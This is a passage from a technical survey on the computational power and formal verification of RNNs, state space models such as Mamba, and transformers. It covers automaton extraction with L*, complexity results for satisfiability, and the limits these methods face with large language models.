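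| Saturated network | Memory after n letters | Weighted automata can compute the hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Simple RNN (tanh) | constant | yes |
| GRU | constant | yes |
| QRNN | proportional to log n | yes |
| LSTM | proportional to log n | no |

The QRNN (quasi-recurrent neural network) is similar to an LSTM but faster, and its gates depend only on the last few input letters. It can count, but the count cannot affect its gates, so it cannot recognise words that begin with equal numbers of a's and b's and continue in any way, no matter which classifier is applied to its final state. An LSTM can recognise these words because it can detect when the counts match and retain that information.

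These theorems describe saturated networks. Merrill and colleagues expect ordinary trained networks to follow a similar order but do not prove it.

*On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019) shows that simple RNNs with finite precision accept exactly the regular languages. Every such network therefore has an equivalent DFA, but the DFA can be far too large to learn. In the other direction, the proof turns a DFA into a ReLU network with one hidden unit for each pair of state and letter, so the two-state DFA for parity over two letters would take four units.

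### State space models cannot represent parity

In Mamba, each entry of the state follows h_t = a_t h_(t−1) + u_t, where a_t and u_t depend on the input and a_t is never negative. Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn (2024) prove in *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* that no finite-precision model of this kind can recognise parity for inputs of every length.

To see why, suppose the input is a long run of o's. In the first layer a_t and u_t are then the same at every step, so each entry either approaches a limit or keeps moving in one direction, without ever alternating. The layer then normalises its values, which removes any steady growth, so the next layer receives an almost constant input. Eventually the output after an odd number of o's is practically the same as after an even number. A negative multiplier would solve the problem, because an entry that starts at 1, changes sign at every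 o and keeps its value at every c records the parity exactly.

More generally, the regular languages that these models can recognise are exactly the star-free ones. A language is star-free if we can build it from single letters with union, concatenation and complement, without a repetition operator. The property "never two o in a row" is star-free because it is the complement of "any word, then oo, then any word". Languages that require counting in cycles, such as parity, are not star-free.

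The experiments agreed with the theory. Sarrof and colleagues trained Mamba on 27 languages with words of up to 50 letters and tested it on words of up to 100. It learned all 11 star-free languages and handled the longer words perfectly. It did poorly on the seven regular languages that are not star-free, while LSTMs learned all 27 languages.

An algorithm can decide whether a DFA's language is star-free, so a verifier can use the theorem to check a surrogate. If L* produces a DFA for a Mamba model and the DFA's language is not star-free, the DFA must disagree with the model on some word, even if it has passed every random test. The two-state parity automaton is one such DFA.

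Mamba can also count by keeping a_t at 1, so it can recognise balanced brackets if its integers can grow without limit. *On the Expressiveness of State Space Models via Temporal Logics* (Alsmann, Noori and Lange, 2026) shows that state space models recognise only regular languages once the total number of bits is fixed.

Newer linear designs avoid the restriction on parity. According to *Yggdrasil* (2026), Grazzi and colleagues showed in 2025 that linear recurrences can recognise any regular language if their update matrices are products of certain reflection-like matrices with eigenvalues between −1 and 1. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) reports that some linear RNNs can track the state of any finite automaton, while Mamba and the earlier S4 cannot if standard conjectures in complexity theory hold. Anyone verifying a linear RNN therefore needs to know its exact update rule, because the term covers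 both kinds.

### How hard it is to verify a state space model

*The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (Alsmann and Lange, 2025) studies the problem of deciding whether a given model accepts any word. Many verification questions reduce to this one. For example, to check that a model rejects every input containing a suspicious symbol, one asks whether it accepts any such input.

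The problem is undecidable in general, as it is for other RNNs, but the proof needs much less precision. The proof uses a Minsky machine, which has finitely many states and two counters. Each step adds 1 to a counter, subtracts 1 from it or tests whether it is 0. No algorithm can decide whether such a machine reaches its final state.

The network does not run the machine. It reads a word that is supposed to be a log of a run, with each letter naming an action and the state that follows it, and checks the log in three layers:

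1. The first layer keeps running totals. It adds 1 for each increment and subtracts 1 for each decrement, which gives both counter values at every step.
2. The second layer recovers the previous state and checks each step. It outputs 1 for an error, such as a move the machine does not allow, a counter below 0 or a failed test for zero.
3. The third layer adds up the errors. The network accepts if the total is 0 and the last letter names the final state.

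Suppose a log records adding 1 to the first counter and then subtracting 1 twice. The running total after the third action is −1, so the second layer signals an error and the network rejects the log. The network accepts some word exactly when the machine has a run that reaches the final state.

Storing a counter's value after n steps takes about log₂ n bits, or 20 bits for a million steps. The problem therefore remains undecidable even if precision grows only with the logarithm of the input length.

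Limiting the length or the precision makes the problem decidable. The table shows how difficult it then is.

| Restriction | Same update matrix at every step (such as S4) | Input-dependent diagonal update (such as Mamba) |
|---|---|---|
| None | undecidable | undecidable |
| Maximum length, written in unary | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Maximum length, written in binary | NP-hard, in NEXP | PSPACE-hard, in NEXP |
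| Constant number of bits | in PSPACE | PSPACE-complete |

The NP-hardness proof encodes the problem of choosing columns of a matrix that add up to a given vector. The input word lists the chosen columns, the recurrent layer adds them up, and the output layer checks that the total equals the vector and that no column appears twice.

With b bits per number, L layers and d entries per layer, the model has at most 2^(Ldb) states. If it accepts a very long word, some state must occur twice, and deleting the letters between the two occurrences gives a shorter accepted word. Alsmann and Lange conclude that if the model accepts any word, it accepts one with at most 2^(2Ldb) letters. A search can guess this word one letter at a time, storing only the current state and the number of letters guessed so far.

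For two layers of 64 entries with 16 bits each, the nondeterministic search needs 6,144 bits (768 bytes) of memory. A deterministic search needs roughly the square of that number of bits, which is a few megabytes. Memory is therefore not an obstacle, but the running time could be impractically long because the shortest accepted word could have up to 2^4096 letters. The argument relies only on the number of bits being fixed, so it also applies to an LSTM. To decide whether the model satisfies a DFA property, the search can also track the state of the property automaton.

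Verifying Mamba-type models is PSPACE-hard even at six bits of precision. Alsmann and Lange translate any formula of linear temporal logic on finite words into a model with one or two layers for each part of the formula. The model accepts a word exactly when the reversed word satisfies the formula. A fast verifier for all such models would therefore also be a fast solver for this logic, which complexity theorists consider very unlikely. This is a worst-case result, and particular trained models may be much easier to verify.

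### Extracting automata from transformers

A transformer can look back at every earlier position instead of updating a hidden state at each step, so the information available to it grows with the input. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) reviews theoretical work on which regular languages transformers can handle. Finite-precision transformers recognise only star-free languages, and later work narrowed the class further. But trained transformers have learned languages inside and outside each of the proposed classes, so the theory does not yet predict whether a small DFA will fit a given model.

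Adriaensen and Maene adapted L* with refinement to transformers in 2024. They replaced the hidden state with the vector from which the transformer computes its output, and the DFA with a Moore machine, which gives each state one of several labels instead of only "accept" or "reject". The extra labels are useful because researchers often train transformers to predict an automaton's current state or the set of valid next symbols. The observation table is unchanged except that its entries are labels instead of 0s and 1s.

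Adriaensen and Maene trained three transformers for each of seven languages over two letters. Each transformer had one layer of width 16 and learned from sequences of 32 letters. For five of the languages, all three extractions returned the target machine, usually in about a fifth of a second.

On the parity task, the transformers predicted the correct state only 46% of the time over the last ten positions of 100-letter sequences, about as often as guessing would. Two of the three extractions still returned the correct parity automaton. Averaged over the three runs, the extracted machines agreed with their transformers on only 50% of these positions. The transformers were correct on sequences of up to about 17 letters on average, and the search for counterexamples evidently stopped before reaching the errors. A verifier who model-checked the parity automaton would have proved properties that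 the transformer does not have.

In another experiment, extraction showed what a faulty transformer had learned. Adriaensen and Maene trained transformers only on valid words. For the language of words that contain only 1s, the transformers got all of the last ten positions wrong, and the extracted machines reproduced the transformers' answers perfectly. The machines lacked the state that records that a word has become invalid, which explains the failure.

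Adriaensen and Maene also discuss a different approach by Zhang and colleagues, who trained an RNN to imitate the transformer and then extracted a DFA from the RNN. Adriaensen and Maene object that the DFA reflects the RNN's internal states, not the transformer's. The intermediate RNN also adds a second source of error, since the RNN may differ from the transformer and the DFA from the RNN.

Later researchers have used other surrogates. Hong and colleagues fitted register automata to transformers that read numbers, and da Silva and Yovine learned a tree automaton from a transformer trained on balanced brackets. Both studies used small networks and artificial tasks.

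### What fails for language models

The observation table grows with the alphabet. For n states and s letters, a closed table has at least ns + 1 rows, because the learner must test every letter from every state. The parity table, with two states and two letters, has five rows. With ten states and an alphabet of 100,000 tokens, the table would have at least a million rows. It would also need at least four columns to tell ten states apart by yes/no answers, which makes at least four million entries. At 100 answers a second, filling them in would take at least 11 hours.

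This would be slow but possible with ten states, but even simple behaviour can need billions. To repeat any two-token phrase from its input, a model with a 100,000-token vocabulary must distinguish 100,000², or 10 billion, phrases, and an exact DFA needs a separate state for each. With one row for each pair of state and token, the table would need 10^15 rows.

A language model produces free text instead of a yes/no answer. A verifier can add a classifier for the replies, but the verdict then covers only the violations that the classifier detects. Language models also usually choose tokens at random, so the same prompt can get different replies, and L* cannot handle contradictory answers to one query. Always choosing the most likely token makes the answers repeatable, but the result then applies only to a model used that way.

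The sampling distribution is also a problem. Sampling tokens uniformly at random produces gibberish, and gives any particular ten-token sentence a probability of 10^−50. Conversation logs are more realistic, but they differ between products and change over time. Researchers have not agreed on a distribution that would make an error bound meaningful across uses.

Carrasco and colleagues dealt with GPT-2's large alphabet by restricting the model's output. Their learner skips every symbol whose probability is 0 after this restriction, so the table needs rows only for symbols that can occur. On random automata with 1,000 states and ten symbols, where about 90% of the next-symbol probabilities were 0, skipping these symbols made learning about 24 times as fast.

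The restriction can also change the model's behaviour. In one example, keeping only the two most likely symbols removes the end marker from one state, and 70% of generated sequences then never end. GPT-2's tokeniser treats "medicine" as one token after a space and otherwise splits it into three ("med", "ic" and "ine"), whose probabilities the method multiplies. This helps explain why the most likely fields of study in the gender bias experiment depended on the tokeniser setting. Even the 994 numeric tokens in the largest test, where the fit weakened, are a small part of GPT-2's vocabulary.

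Grouping similar inputs, as Slimi and colleagues do for numbers, would also shrink the table. If a verifier could sort 100,000 tokens into 50 classes, a table for ten states would need about 500 rows instead of a million. This works only if the model responds the same way to every token in a class, which is doubtful for words whose meaning depends on context.

Xie and Alanwar's certificates don't require a surrogate model, and they address attacks made through the context, such as long prompts that weaken a model's safeguards. However, they apply to the outputs of small classifiers, not to generated text.

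Direct random testing still works for a language model of any size. A tester draws a prompt from a chosen distribution, runs the model as it would be used, and uses a classifier to check whether the reply breaks the rule. If the classifier flags no violation in a series of independent trials, the PAC bound described earlier applies to the violations it would detect. The bound holds even when the model's replies are random, because the probability is taken over both prompts and replies.

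### Coverage by architecture

The sizes below are from the larger experiments with each method. For methods that learn automata, alphabet size and the number of states matter more than the number of units.

| Architecture | Method | Guarantee | Size tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple RNN (ReLU) | invariants (Jacoby and colleagues) | proof of robustness near one input, up to a chosen number of steps | two recurrent layers of up to 8 units, 20 steps |
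| Simple RNN (ReLU) | linear bounds with splitting (Lin and Hong) | proof of robustness near one input of fixed length | 64 units, 45 steps |
| LSTM | bounding planes (Lin and colleagues) | proof of robustness near one input of fixed length | three layers of 32 units, 4 steps |
| Mamba, minGRU | intervals for repeated contexts (Xie and Alanwar) | proof for any number of copies of a passage, in exact arithmetic | two layers |
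| LSTM | L* with refinement (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav) | no bound on the error | 500 units, languages with ten states |
| LSTM | property-directed verification (Khmelnitsky and colleagues) | certain violations, or a PAC bound | five letters, languages with up to 30 states |
| LSTM | learning the violations (Mayr and colleagues) | certain violations, or a PAC bound | 29 types of log message |
| GRU policy | sampling of feasible hidden states (Marzari and Marchesini) | estimated share of violations, with a gap in the proof | 32 units per agent |
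| Transformer | Moore machine extraction (Adriaensen and Maene) | no bound on the error | one layer of width 16, two letters |
| GPT-2 with restricted output | probabilistic automaton (Carrasco and colleagues) | measured fit | 994 tokens |
| Any network with a yes/no answer | random testing | certain violations, or a PAC bound | not limited by network size |
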